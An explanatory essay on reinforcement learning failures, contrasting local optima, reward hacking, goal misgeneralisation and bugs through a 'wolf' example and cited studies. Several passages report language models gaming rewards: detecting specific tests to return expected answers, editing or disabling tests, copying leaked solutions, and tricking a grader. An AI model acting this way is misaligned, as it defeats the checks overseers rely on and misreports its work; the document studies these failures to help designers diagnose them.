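The same paper describes how gradients can vanish. In a long chain of states with the reward at the far end, an agent that picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in each state almost never reaches the reward. For a chain of 602 states, the paper's bound implies a gradient smaller than $10^{-71}$, although the policy is far from optimal. The proof sets the probabilities differently, but the wolf example involves a similar difficulty. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve the chain with a reasonable amount of experience, so the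 difficulty comes from following the gradient rather than from the task.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, showed how sensitive training can be to its starting point, even with exact gradients. Their example has one state and three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Both starting policies choose the worst action 94% of the time. One gives the best action a probability of 5% and the second-best 1%, and the other reverses these. The first policy came close to the optimum within 100 iterations. The second took over 7,000 iterations to escape from the 0.9 action.

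In this example, the number for each action changes at a rate of $\pi(a)\,(r(a) - \bar r)$, where $r(a)$ is the action's reward and $\bar r$ is the current average reward. At the second starting point, this rate is 0.038 for the second-best action and 0.009 for the best one, so the second-best action soon has most of the probability. The average reward is then nearly 0.9, and the number for the best action grows at a rate of only about 0.1 times that action's tiny probability.

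Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace such traps to actions that are worse than the habitual one. These actions lower the average reward, which makes the habitual action look better than average, so training strengthens it further. In the same way, the wolf's failed chases make crashing look better than average.

How long the wait can be is the subject of a proof by Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. They constructed tasks with at most three actions per state in which the number of iterations needed for even moderate accuracy is at least

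$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants. The result holds even though the gradients are exact, each state is equally likely to be the starting state, and the initial policy gives every action the same probability.

The tasks are chains in which later states depend on earlier ones. Learning the right action in one state takes at least roughly T^1.5 iterations, where T is the number needed two states earlier. If one state took 1,000 iterations, the states two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Li and colleagues designed these chains to be difficult and don't give values for the constants, so the theorem can't be used to predict the training time for an ordinary game. It does show that there is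 no general guarantee that softmax policy gradients will finish in a reasonable time.

### Committing too early to what worked

A variant called the *natural policy gradient* avoids much of this delay when gradients are exact, because it doesn't shrink the updates for rare actions. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove that this speed becomes dangerous when the program must estimate gradients from sampled actions.

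Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.5, and each starts with a probability of 50%. Each time the agent picks an action, the natural update adds the action's reward, divided by its probability, to that action's number. With a step size of 1, picking the worse action three times in a row raises its probability from 50% to 73%, then 84%, then 91%. By our calculation, about 24% of runs would never try the better action.

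The plain softmax update adds the reward multiplied by $1 - \pi(a)$ to the number for the chosen action. The update shrinks as the action becomes more likely, so the agent always keeps enough chance of trying the alternative. Mei and colleagues show that the plain method reaches the best action in probability, though slowly. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, a method that learns only from its own samples can't both converge faster than roughly $1/t$ and be certain of finding the best action.

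They suggest that this explains why widely used algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which builds on the natural gradient, succeed with some seeds and fail with others. Their analysis assumes positive rewards without noise, and its main examples have only one state. With positive rewards and no correction, even a poor action becomes more likely every time the agent tries it. Practical programs usually subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, so that an action becomes more likely only if it earns more than the baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that a suitable baseline can restore convergence to the best policy. Premature commitment is therefore a plausible cause of the differences between seeds, but probably only one of several.

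None of the positive guarantees covers an ordinary neural network, because changing one of its weights affects many states at once. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows that in a related setting, where a program learns from stored data and the actions share features, the number of local optima can grow exponentially with the number of actions. This can happen even with one situation and no noise. A designer who has read that policy gradients always find the best policy should check whether the theorem applies only to policies stored as a table.

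### The return around a trained policy

One way to study the obstacles training faces is to change a trained network slightly and measure the return again. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) did this for 27 standard environments. They trained an agent with PPO in each one, changed the weights of the best saved policy along two random directions, and plotted the average return as a surface, with hills where it was high.

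The reward surfaces for simple control tasks such as CartPole had wide hills that often filled the plot. But among Atari games with rare rewards, the surface for Private Eye had a large region with no reward and a much higher peak far away. In Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture, training had missed better policies close to the one it found. Where the surfaces for these Atari games weren't flat, they were often so noisy that a few episodes would give little evidence of which policy was better.

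A flat region would also stop the wolf, because the gradient gives no direction when no nearby policy changes the return. But these plots can't prove that a policy is a local optimum. A network has thousands of parameters or more, and a policy at a peak along two random directions may still improve along a third. The plots for Montezuma's Revenge even show that the agent was not at a peak, since some nearby policies were better.

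Sullivan and colleagues also measured the return along the direction in which training would move the network. In nearly every environment they found what they call cliffs, where a small change to the network causes a sudden drop in return. These are unrelated to the cliff in the grid. Too large a training step can take an agent from a good policy to a region of low reward, from which it may have trouble recovering.

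To test whether these drops affect training, they compared 12 saved policies near a cliff with 12 others. They trained each for another 2,048 steps under eight combinations of settings. With A2C, an older policy gradient method, the average return near cliffs fell under all eight combinations, by between 0.3% and 8.5%. Away from cliffs, it rose under seven. With PPO, the average return never changed by more than 0.4% in either group.

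The A2C results are good evidence that the drops are real, but weaker evidence that PPO handles them well, because PPO hardly changed the return anywhere in this short test. A method that barely moves will avoid the drops but will also be slow to leave a plateau.

### Rewards that point away from the goal

Sometimes the agent does receive informative rewards, but they lead it in the wrong direction. Suppose the wolf gained a point for every metre it moved closer to a sheep and lost a point for every metre it moved away. The wolf is at a fence, with the sheep three metres away directly on the other side and a gap four metres along the fence. At the gap the wolf is five metres from the sheep, so it loses two points getting there. Going round and catching the sheep still scores far more than waiting at the fence, but each small step towards the gap lowers the return.

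Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, built a milder version of this problem. Their agent moves across a square with two goals. The nearer goal gives 1 point, the farther one gives 10, and the agent loses 0.01 points per step. From the start, the nearer goal is about 8 steps away and the farther one about 16, at right angles to the first. Going straight to the nearer goal therefore scores about 0.92, and going straight to the farther one scores about 9.84.

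The farther goal is clearly better, so the reward is right. But an agent that can reliably reach the nearer goal would get less reward by switching unless it reached the farther one in more than about 9% of its attempts. The threshold is higher if failed attempts take a long time. Like the wolf, this agent has a worse option that is easy to learn and a better one that yields more reward only after practice.

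Jordan and colleagues trained agents with 800 randomly chosen step sizes for each combination of network and update rule, for up to 100,000 episodes per run. With small steps, the agents learned slowly but usually succeeded. Above the best step size, they took longer and failed more often. They became almost completely predictable before they learned to reach the farther, better goal, and then their return stayed flat. In a few runs, the agent found it much later. The "cliff" in the paper's title refers to the sharp fall in the chance of success as the step size increases.

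Large steps also made the return drop suddenly in some runs that later succeeded. Those agents could recover because they were still trying different actions. This supports the paper's explanation that lost exploration did more harm than the sudden drops. The explanation is incomplete, though, because some agents with neural networks failed even with small steps.

The Lego arm that tipped over its block may have got stuck for a similar reason. A designer can look for such cases by following the intended behaviour step by step and checking whether the return falls along the way. Training is likely to get stuck at a fall that lasts for many steps or that an untrained agent can't get past.

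### Loss of variety in language models

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and draws each token from a list of probabilities. Researchers measure how varied these choices are with *entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

A wolf that chases in half of its episodes has an entropy of 0.69 in its choice between chasing and crashing. The first wolf in the table chases in 7.5% of its episodes at its low point, which gives an entropy of 0.27.

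Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy in language models as well. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many policy gradient methods naturally do this during training, which leaves the model less able to explore. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps and the agent stopped exploring. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that entropy fell rapidly on two sets of mathematics problems under GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same question.

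According to *R^3* (2026), Cui and colleagues reported in 2025 that entropy collapses early in training and that performance then stops improving too soon. *RAGEN* (2025), which studies language-model agents that act over several turns, describes an "Echo Trap" in which agents keep repeating patterns of reasoning that earned reward earlier. This resembles the HalfCheetah example, except that the agent settles on a phrase or a line of argument instead of a backflip.

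The loss of variety is more serious in long tasks. *Long-MDR* (2026), on research agents that work through many steps, points out that a modest fall in variety at each step can greatly reduce the variety of whole attempts. Suppose a better solution needs three unusual choices, each with a probability of 5%. The agent makes all three in one attempt in 8,000. If each probability falls to 1%, that drops to one attempt in a million.

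Low entropy alone doesn't show that training is stuck. A wolf that chases in 99% of its episodes has the same entropy as one that chases in 1%, and the best policy on the cliff grid has zero entropy because it makes no random choices. *Long-MDR* therefore diagnoses a collapse only when entropy keeps falling while the reward has stopped rising. This rule is sensible, but it would also flag a model that has reached the best score it can get.

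Researchers disagree about why variety disappears. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including PPO's limits on the size of its updates and the structure of the model, and adds another, the accumulation of random variation over long training. Petrenko and colleagues found that even numerical precision, the number of digits a computer keeps in its calculations, makes a significant difference. So the wolf's feedback loop probably operates in language models too, but it may not be the main cause in any particular run.

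There is some evidence that the loss of variety is harmful. Petrenko and colleagues report that models trained with their entropy-preserving methods performed better and could still learn well in new environments afterwards. But the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that a fixed reward for entropy isn't enough to keep entropy from collapsing, and that sampling more randomly during training only delays the collapse.

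### Whether the agent seeks the reward

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that reward reinforces behaviour, and that whether an agent ends up seeking reward is a separate question. In policy gradient training, the reward is used to update the network, making the agent's recent actions more or less likely. The trained policy need not represent reward or choose actions in order to get it. On this view, someone who asks why the wolf turns down ten points for a sheep misunderstands what reward does.

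This explains the wolf's behaviour well. In the model, the ten points affect the wolf's skill only through a term multiplied by $a$, so they barely influence a wolf that almost never chases. The wolf has not compared ten points with a crash and preferred the crash.

The argument applies less well to agents that plan. A program that predicts the reward of several possible actions and picks the one with the highest prediction does use reward, or at least predicted reward, to choose. The idealised agent that takes certain death over a life of negative rewards plans in this way.

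The usual reply is that capable agents may come to seek reward even if training doesn't require it. An agent that understands how its work is scored could use that knowledge on many tasks. If finding out what the scorer accepts and producing it earned more reward than honest work, training would reinforce that strategy. Some language models in *ImpossibleBench* wrote code to detect a particular test and return the expected answer, as such an agent would. But they could also have been repeating tricks that earlier training had rewarded, with no general aim of getting a high score.

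Turner argues that reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward, and the reply is that it might, so both can be right. Which kind of agent results matters to a designer because the two would fail differently. An agent that sought reward and knew that a sheep was worth ten points would have a reason to practise hunting even while it was losing points, so it would be less likely to get stuck at the rock. It would also be more likely to look for a fault in the scoring.

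## Experiments that separate the explanations

Most tasks are too complicated for a designer to calculate the return of every policy, so the designer has to run tests on the agent. Five tests are useful, listed here roughly in order of the resources they require: watching recorded episodes, scoring a demonstration of the intended behaviour, starting training from that demonstration, repeating the run with different seeds, and training for longer.

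We can use the cliff grid to check what each test detects, because we already know which explanation is correct. As before, a fall ends the episode. On the 10-point grid, a fall loses 10 points and jumping is the best policy, so the reward is misspecified. On the 100-point grid, walking to the goal scores far more than jumping, so an agent that jumps is stuck in a local optimum.

### Watch the agent and log each reward separately

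This test needs only some recorded episodes and a few lines of code that log each part of the reward separately. PyTorch's checklist *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends both. Recordings can reveal a bug or an exploit that doesn't show up in a graph of the return, and separate logs show whether the agent is concentrating on one part of the reward.

The two-parameter model of the wolf shows why the logs help. This wolf starts by chasing in half of its episodes and catching a sheep in 10% of its chases:

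| Average points per episode | At the start | When it chases least |
|---|---|---|
| Catching sheep | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Hitting rocks | −0.50 | −0.93 |
| Time penalty | −3.05 | −0.54 |
| Return | −3.05 | −1.10 |

The return rises by almost two points, entirely because the wolf loses less to the time penalty. Its income from sheep falls.

Logs show what the agent earns, but not whether it could earn more. According to PyTorch's checklist, an agent that concentrates on one part of the reward may be in a local optimum, because that part was easier to learn. But the agent would do the same if concentrating on that part were the best policy. Similarly, a recording of the jump can't show which of the two cliff grids the agent is in.

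*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) automates this kind of reading. One rule warns when the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in under 20% of episodes, since it may be collecting intermediate rewards without finishing the task. Another warns when both figures are below 0.1, which suggests the reward guides the agent too weakly. The rock-seeking wolf would trigger only the second warning. The paper says that the first warning is not proof of reward hacking, and it reports false alarms in some environments.

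Sometimes the recordings are enough to show which explanation is correct. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a language model earned perfect training scores for mathematics while its test accuracy was close to zero. It had learned to add another problem to its answer, and the reward program graded that problem instead of the original one.

Whether a designer notices strange behaviour depends on which episodes they watch. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early run in which coding agents copied leaked solutions in 12.33% of all attempts at one type of task, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward. A designer who watched ten randomly chosen attempts would have a 27% chance of seeing no copying, compared with less than 1% for ten rewarded attempts.

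Recordings can also mislead if the designer makes them under conditions that differ from those in training. ChinAI retells the case of Charles Ofria, who tested simulated organisms in a separate environment and deleted those that replicated too fast. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment and kept replicating outside it.

### Score a demonstration of the intended behaviour

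A script or a person with a controller performs the task, and the training program's own code calculates the return. This usually takes an afternoon. If the demonstration scores higher than the learned policy, a better policy exists and training has not found it. If a skilled demonstration scores lower, the reward or the environment is wrong. A script that walks the 13-step route scores −13 on both cliff grids, which is lower than the jump's score on the 10-point grid and much higher than its score on the 100-point grid.

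Even a clumsy demonstration proves that the learned policy is not the best one if it scores higher than that policy, whereas a demonstration that scores lower may just be a poor one. For example, a player who steers the wolf to a sheep in 40% of games, and uses the full 60 seconds in every game, averages −2. This is worse than the −1.1 for crashing, although a better player would score well above −1.1.

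The designer also needs enough games. A player who succeeds in 60% of such games averages 0, which is better than crashing. But over ten games, this player would average less than −1.1 about one time in six, and so wrongly appear worse than crashing. Over a hundred games, the chance of that mistake falls to about 1%.

The demonstrator must have the same inputs and actions as the agent. In Pardo and colleagues' ten-step task, where jumping is rewarded only on the last step, a person with a clock would beat an agent without one. The designer might then conclude that the agent was stuck in a local optimum, even though it had found the best policy its inputs allowed.

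In a small task, a program can replace the demonstrator by calculating the best policy exactly. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a classroom exercise, does this for a grid with a goal eight steps away and a pit four steps away. When a user sets the reward for entering a pit to +5, the agent learns to go there. The discount factor is 0.95, and the published results fit a goal worth 10 points and a loss of 0.1 for every step before the last. The returns are then

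$$\text{goal: } 10(0.95)^7 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) \approx 6.38$$

$$\text{pit: } 5(0.95)^3 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) \approx 4.00$$

With a reward of +5 in the pit, the goal is still the better destination, so an agent that settles on the pit is stuck in a local optimum. The pit becomes the best destination only when its reward exceeds 7.774. *Q-Learning Lab* warns teachers not to call the +5 case reward hacking, and recommends that classes compare the agent with the calculated best policy. The mistake is easy to make because the reward was put in the pit deliberately.

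A demonstration that scores higher than the odd behaviour shows that the odd behaviour is not the best policy. The reward could still be flawed, because a loophole that the agent has not found might score higher than both.

### Start training from the demonstration

The designer first trains the network to copy the demonstrated moves, then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning under the actual reward. This takes more work, because copying usually requires many demonstrations and the designer has to run the training again. The copied behaviour should persist or improve if the original agent was stuck in a local optimum, but if the reward is wrong, the agent should drift away from the demonstrations while its return goes up.

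On the 10-point grid, an agent that follows the 13-step route but moves at random a tenth of the time will step off the cliff on its first move in about one episode in 40. This scores −10, which is better than walking to the goal, so training makes the jump more likely. On the 100-point grid, the same fall scores −100, so the agent keeps walking to the goal, though the random moves may lead it to learn a route further from the edge.

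The copy does not have to be very good. Suppose a copied wolf chases in 90% of its episodes and succeeds in 30% of its chases, well below the break-even rate of 49%. In the two-parameter model, the share of episodes with a chase dips only to 89.7% before rising, because the wolf gets so much practice. A wolf that copied only the willingness to chase, and caught a sheep in 1% of its chases, would still end up at the rock.

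If the copied behaviour disappears, the designer should check whether the return rose or fell. The return falls when too large a training step ruins a good policy, as can happen near the sudden drops that Sullivan and colleagues measured. If the return rises as the agent abandons the demonstration, the reward is a much more likely cause.

Persistence is weaker evidence, because an agent can keep doing the right thing under a bad reward if it never finds the loophole. Persistence also doesn't mean that the demonstration was the best policy. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) notes that agents that start from demonstrations often struggle to do much better than the demonstrator.

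The demonstrations can contain the fault. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its tests in another. The models could edit both files, so they could pass by solving the puzzle, changing it or disabling the tests. They were rewarded for passing and, to a small extent, for correct formatting. The researchers separately checked whether each answer solved the original puzzle, but did not use that check in training.

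Under reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat and the other six got better at the real puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models that had not cheated on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which remained because the researchers kept every solution that passed the tests. After further reinforcement learning, two of the models reached peak cheating rates of 80–90%, while one larger model, Llama3.1-8B, still hardly cheated. Some models stopped producing correct solutions they had already learned.

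The reward had the same loophole in every run. Most of the models had trouble finding it through exploration, and a few demonstrations solved that problem. A designer who had seen only the six models that did not exploit the loophole might have concluded that the reward was sound.

### Repeat the run with different seeds

The designer can repeat training with ten different random seeds. If training sometimes gets stuck under a good reward, some seeds should succeed and others fail. If the reward is wrong and the exploit is easy to find, every seed should end up with the exploit. Running ten seeds takes ten times as much compute as running one, but the designer can run them in parallel.

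Irpan's pendulum runs show the first pattern. Three out of ten seeds failed, even though the reward was well shaped and he had already fixed the bugs in his program. He writes that "a 30% failure rate counts as working", and points to a published graph for HalfCheetah in which about a quarter of the runs failed.

A designer who had run the pendulum only once might have seen a failure and started rewriting a good reward. Three runs are not much better, because if 30% of runs fail, all three will succeed about a third of the time, hiding the problem. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate, since three failures in ten are consistent with a true failure rate from about 7% to 65%.

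When only some seeds produce the intended behaviour, the designer can use a successful run as a demonstration and compare its return with those of the odd runs. If the successful run scores higher, the odd runs were stuck in local optima; if it scores lower, they found an exploit that it missed. Missing observations can also make behaviour differ between seeds, as they did for Pardo and colleagues' car in a queue, so the designer should check for them first.

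When every seed produces the odd behaviour, the designer learns much less. Changing the seed changes the network's initial weights and its random moves, but every untrained wolf can hit rocks easily and struggles to catch sheep. If nearly all starting points lead to the same poor policy, every seed tested can end up there. If one run in a hundred avoids it, ten runs will all fail about 90% of the time, and the designer would need roughly 300 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

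*Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) reports 20 independent runs of a small space-trading game, in which 13 agents learned the same wrong policy and only one learned the right one. With a redesigned reward, ten of 20 agents learned the right policy. The most common result across seeds can therefore be wrong, but the game is not a clean example of a local optimum because it had two objectives instead of a single return.

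### Train for longer, or explore more

More training and exploration should help an agent stuck in a local optimum, because they give it more chances to find the better policy. They should make reward hacking worse, because the agent gets better at exploiting the fault. An agent that keeps exploring the 100-point grid may eventually reach the goal often enough to learn the route, while on the 10-point grid it will only jump more reliably.

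To use this test, the designer needs a measure of success separate from the reward, such as the number of sheep caught, and should plot both. The test can take the most compute of the five and has no obvious stopping point. In the two-parameter model, doubling a run of 10 units would stop the wolf that starts with a 10% catch rate from crashing, but the one that starts with 5% would still crash.

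The designer should also switch exploration off when measuring the result, because random moves can make a good policy score badly.

#### What happens to faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and measured the true reward separately. They made the agents more capable mostly by enlarging their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

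The true reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine faulty rewards, suddenly in four of them. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed but meant that the stopped car never finished its journey.

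Pan and colleagues directly tested the effect of longer training only in the game Riverraid, using a reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly. The true reward at first rose along with the faulty one, then fell. This is the expected pattern for a badly specified reward, but it is only one result. Their evidence on network size is broader, although a larger network may also represent strategies that a small one never could, however long it trained.

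The larger networks did no harm under four of the nine faulty rewards. A designer who sees the true result keep improving can therefore conclude that any fault in the reward has not mattered yet.

#### Goodhart's law

Researchers often explain this pattern by *Goodhart's law*, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) investigated how often it applies. They generated small tasks of several kinds, including ordinary grids, cliff grids and random networks of states. For each task, they drew a true reward at random and made ten faulty versions that differed from it by increasing amounts. They then calculated policies that pursued each faulty reward more and more strictly.

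Because the program knew the rules of each task and calculated the policies exactly, no agent could get stuck in a local optimum. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the faulty reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Some of the faulty rewards were very close to the true one, so the figure is little guide to how often this happens with the rewards that designers actually write.

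The explanation is geometric. Let $\eta(s,a)$ be how often a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The return is then a weighted sum:

$$J = \sum_{s,a} \eta(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

At first, training can often increase several useful frequencies at once. Eventually it reaches a limit, such as the length of the day, and has to reduce one frequency to increase another.

Suppose an agent spends a share $x$ of its day on one job and $y$ on another, with $x + y \le 1$. The designer values them at $x + 2y$, but the reward is $2x + y$. An agent that starts idle and follows the steepest increase in reward adds two minutes of the first job for every minute of the second. When the day is full, $x = 2/3$ and $y = 1/3$, and the true value has risen from 0 to 1.33. The agent can then earn more reward only by moving time from the second job to the first. At $x = 1$, the reward has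 risen from 1.67 to 2, and the true value has fallen from 1.33 to 1.

Karwowski and colleagues used this geometry to work out when to stop. Their method prevented the drop in every case they tested, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the task. It also requires a limit on how far the reward can be from the true one, and designers who don't yet know whether their reward is wrong will seldom have such a limit.

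A reader of the forum post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which presents the paper, objected that in the best-known cases the measure breaks down completely in new conditions rather than being slightly wrong everywhere. For example, when officials paid for dead snakes, people began farming snakes. One of the researchers replied that two rewards can seem close for familiar behaviour and still be far apart by the paper's measure. Another reader doubted that the result carries over to language models, whose training is probably very different from the paper's exact calculations. Both objections limit what we can conclude from the 19.3% figure, but the geometric explanation doesn't depend on it.

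#### Language models

Recent work on language models has also found reward rising while accuracy falls. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models that handle images and text, and checked their answers independently. In one small model, reward rose steadily while correctness fell, and the rate of reward hacking reached 42.6%. Hacking was even more common among answers whose reward had improved since the start of training, so the training was reinforcing the hacks. *What Broke & Why* describes a run where reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

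The independent measure has to be good enough to show this. The same book describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the author increased the number of samples from 36 to 500.

A robot's success rate can rise while one of its faults gets worse. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots rewarded by a program that scored images of their work. The program scored successes above failures, and the robots succeeded more often as training went on, but they also acted on the wrong object more often. Most early failures made little progress and scored low, while handling the wrong object looked like progress. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-object errors. A designer who had scored only a successful demonstration, or plotted only the success rate, would have missed this.

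#### When the curves mislead

The main weakness of this test is that an early stage of learning can look just like reward hacking on a graph. In the two-parameter model, the wolf's return rises while it catches fewer sheep, before it learns to hunt. The designer can tell the two apart by comparing the agent's return with that of a skilled demonstration. An agent that is hacking the reward will eventually exceed the demonstration's return, while the wolf at the rock is still far below it.

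True performance can also recover late under an imperfect reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) generated many answers to each question and kept the one that a faulty reward rated highest. Choosing from more answers often lowered the true quality of the chosen answer, but in some cases the quality fell or stayed flat and then suddenly improved once the number of answers was large. The models did not learn during this selection, so the result is only an analogy for longer training, but it is a reason for caution about assuming that a recent drop in true performance will continue.

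### Ruling out a software bug

A bug can cause behaviour that looks like the result of a local optimum or a badly specified environment. For example, a wolf could run into rocks despite a perfect reward if the program swapped "left" and "right" after an update. The chapter on failures in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers simulator bugs and off-by-one errors alongside reward hacking and exploration traps.

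PyTorch's checklist recommends first running the learning program on small tasks whose best return is known. The original cliff grid is a good choice. If Q-learning does not take the 13-step route after ample training and with exploration switched off, the designer should look for a bug or bad settings before blaming the wolf's reward. Passing this test rules out faults only in the code that the two tasks share.

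Irpan expected to reproduce a published algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took him six because of several bugs. He had experience in the field and could ask the algorithm's first author for help, so a designer without these advantages would probably take longer.

Another quick check is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. This can't change which policy is best, but it significantly changed how well agents performed in a study by Henderson and colleagues that Irpan cites. If the odd behaviour disappears after rescaling, something in the training caused it.

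### Ruling out goal misgeneralisation

Sometimes an agent behaves as intended throughout training but strangely in new situations, because it competently pursues a different goal from the one the designer meant. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin.

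The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not have learned the difference from the reward.

When the wall at the end was made passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to find the wall. In a maze game, another agent learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

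Counting the number of coins collected would not have been enough to expose the CoinRun failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Many coins presumably lay on the way to the end of the level. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin.

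The designer can test for this by putting the agent back in its training conditions. If the odd behaviour disappears there, the agent is neither stuck in a local optimum nor hacking the reward, because both show up during training. The designer can also compare scores under the reward function, which are high for an agent that hacks the reward and low for one that runs past the coin.

A second test is to vary the training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

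### The verdict on the wolf

The wolf was probably stuck, most likely on a plateau. More training reportedly stopped the crashing, the opposite of what one would expect if crashing were the best policy. If the wolf regularly caught sheep after the extra training and the rules had not changed, its earlier policy was not the best available.

The other explanations fit less well. Goal misgeneralisation is unlikely because the wolves were already behaving strangely during training. A bug could have slowed the learning, but the program could evidently learn to hunt.

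The evidence is still thin because ChinAI's second-hand account includes no learning curves for the return or the number of sheep caught, and no separate totals for the three rewards. The account also doesn't show that the team changed only the number of iterations. A slower sheep, a shorter time limit or a different exploration setting could also have produced the improvement. If the team kept both networks, it could settle much of this in an afternoon by running each for a few hundred games under the original rules and comparing the returns.

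### From observation to likely cause

| Observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A demonstration outscores the learned policy, and persists when training starts from it | The agent was stuck |
| A skilled demonstration scores lower than the learned policy | Wrong reward or environment |
| The return rises as a trained copy abandons the demonstration | Wrong reward or environment |
| A demonstration wins only by using information the agent lacks | Missing observations |
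| Some seeds succeed, and score higher than the odd ones | The odd runs were stuck |
| Every seed shows the same odd behaviour | Either a wrong reward or a wide trap; score a demonstration |
| Longer training raises both the return and the intended result | The agent was stuck or had not finished learning |
| The return rises above a skilled demonstration's while the intended result falls | Reward hacking |
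| The return rises but stays below the demonstration's while the intended result falls | The agent is learning an easy way to lose less, and may get stuck there |
| A demonstration beats the learned policy, but a known loophole beats both | Mixed: the agent is stuck now and may hack the reward later |
| Agents behave well until a few demonstrations contain cheating | Mixed: the reward is wrong, but the loophole was hard to find |
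| Behaviour is good in training and odd only in new situations, where it scores badly | Goal misgeneralisation |
| The program fails on a tiny task with a known best return | A software bug or bad settings |

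## Repairing the design without creating a new odd strategy

The designer has to change the rules of the task if the reward or the environment is wrong. But if the rules are sound and the agent is stuck in a local optimum, it needs more useful experience, and changing the rules may introduce a fault. Designers often change the rules for stuck agents because editing one number takes seconds. Before training again, they should calculate what the agent is likely to do under the new rules.

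### Changing the sizes of the rewards

The obvious repair for a wolf that runs at rocks is a bigger penalty for hitting them. Suppose that the time limit is 60 seconds, that a rock is one second away and that a crash ends the episode. When an unskilled wolf chases, it catches a sheep 10% of the time, after 60 seconds, and accidentally hits a rock 30% of the time, after 30 seconds. Otherwise it runs out of time. If the rock penalty is $P$, the average return of chasing is

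$$0.1(10-6) + 0.3(-P-3) + 0.6(-6) = -4.1 - 0.3P.$$

| Rock penalty | Time penalty per second | Crash at once | Unskilled chase | Stand still | Catch after 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −1.1 | −4.4 | −6 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.1 | −7.1 | −6.2 | −6 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.1 | −6.1 | −5.9 | −6 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.02 | −1.02 | −0.32 | −1.2 | 9.6 |

With a rock penalty of 7, the wolf stops crashing and freezes, because a chase now carries a 30% risk of a heavily penalised accident. It then gets no practice at hunting, so it is as stuck as it was at the rock. PyTorch's checklist describes a similar trap. If an action, such as submitting finished work, leads to failure early in training, the agent may learn never to use it, even when the task requires it.

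With a penalty of 6, chasing is the best of the three options by a tenth of a point. It is best only if the penalty is between about 5.7 and 6.3, and this range depends on how often the wolf catches a sheep. If the wolf succeeded in 8% of its chases instead of 10%, a penalty of 6 would make standing still the best option. At catch rates below about 8.7%, no rock penalty makes chasing best.

The value 6 suits only one level of skill and one time limit, so the designer would have to search again after changing either. A designer who found 6 by trial and error might conclude only that the original penalty was too small. Irpan calls this kind of adjustment "a very unfulfilling fight" and writes that he never felt he had learnt anything from it.

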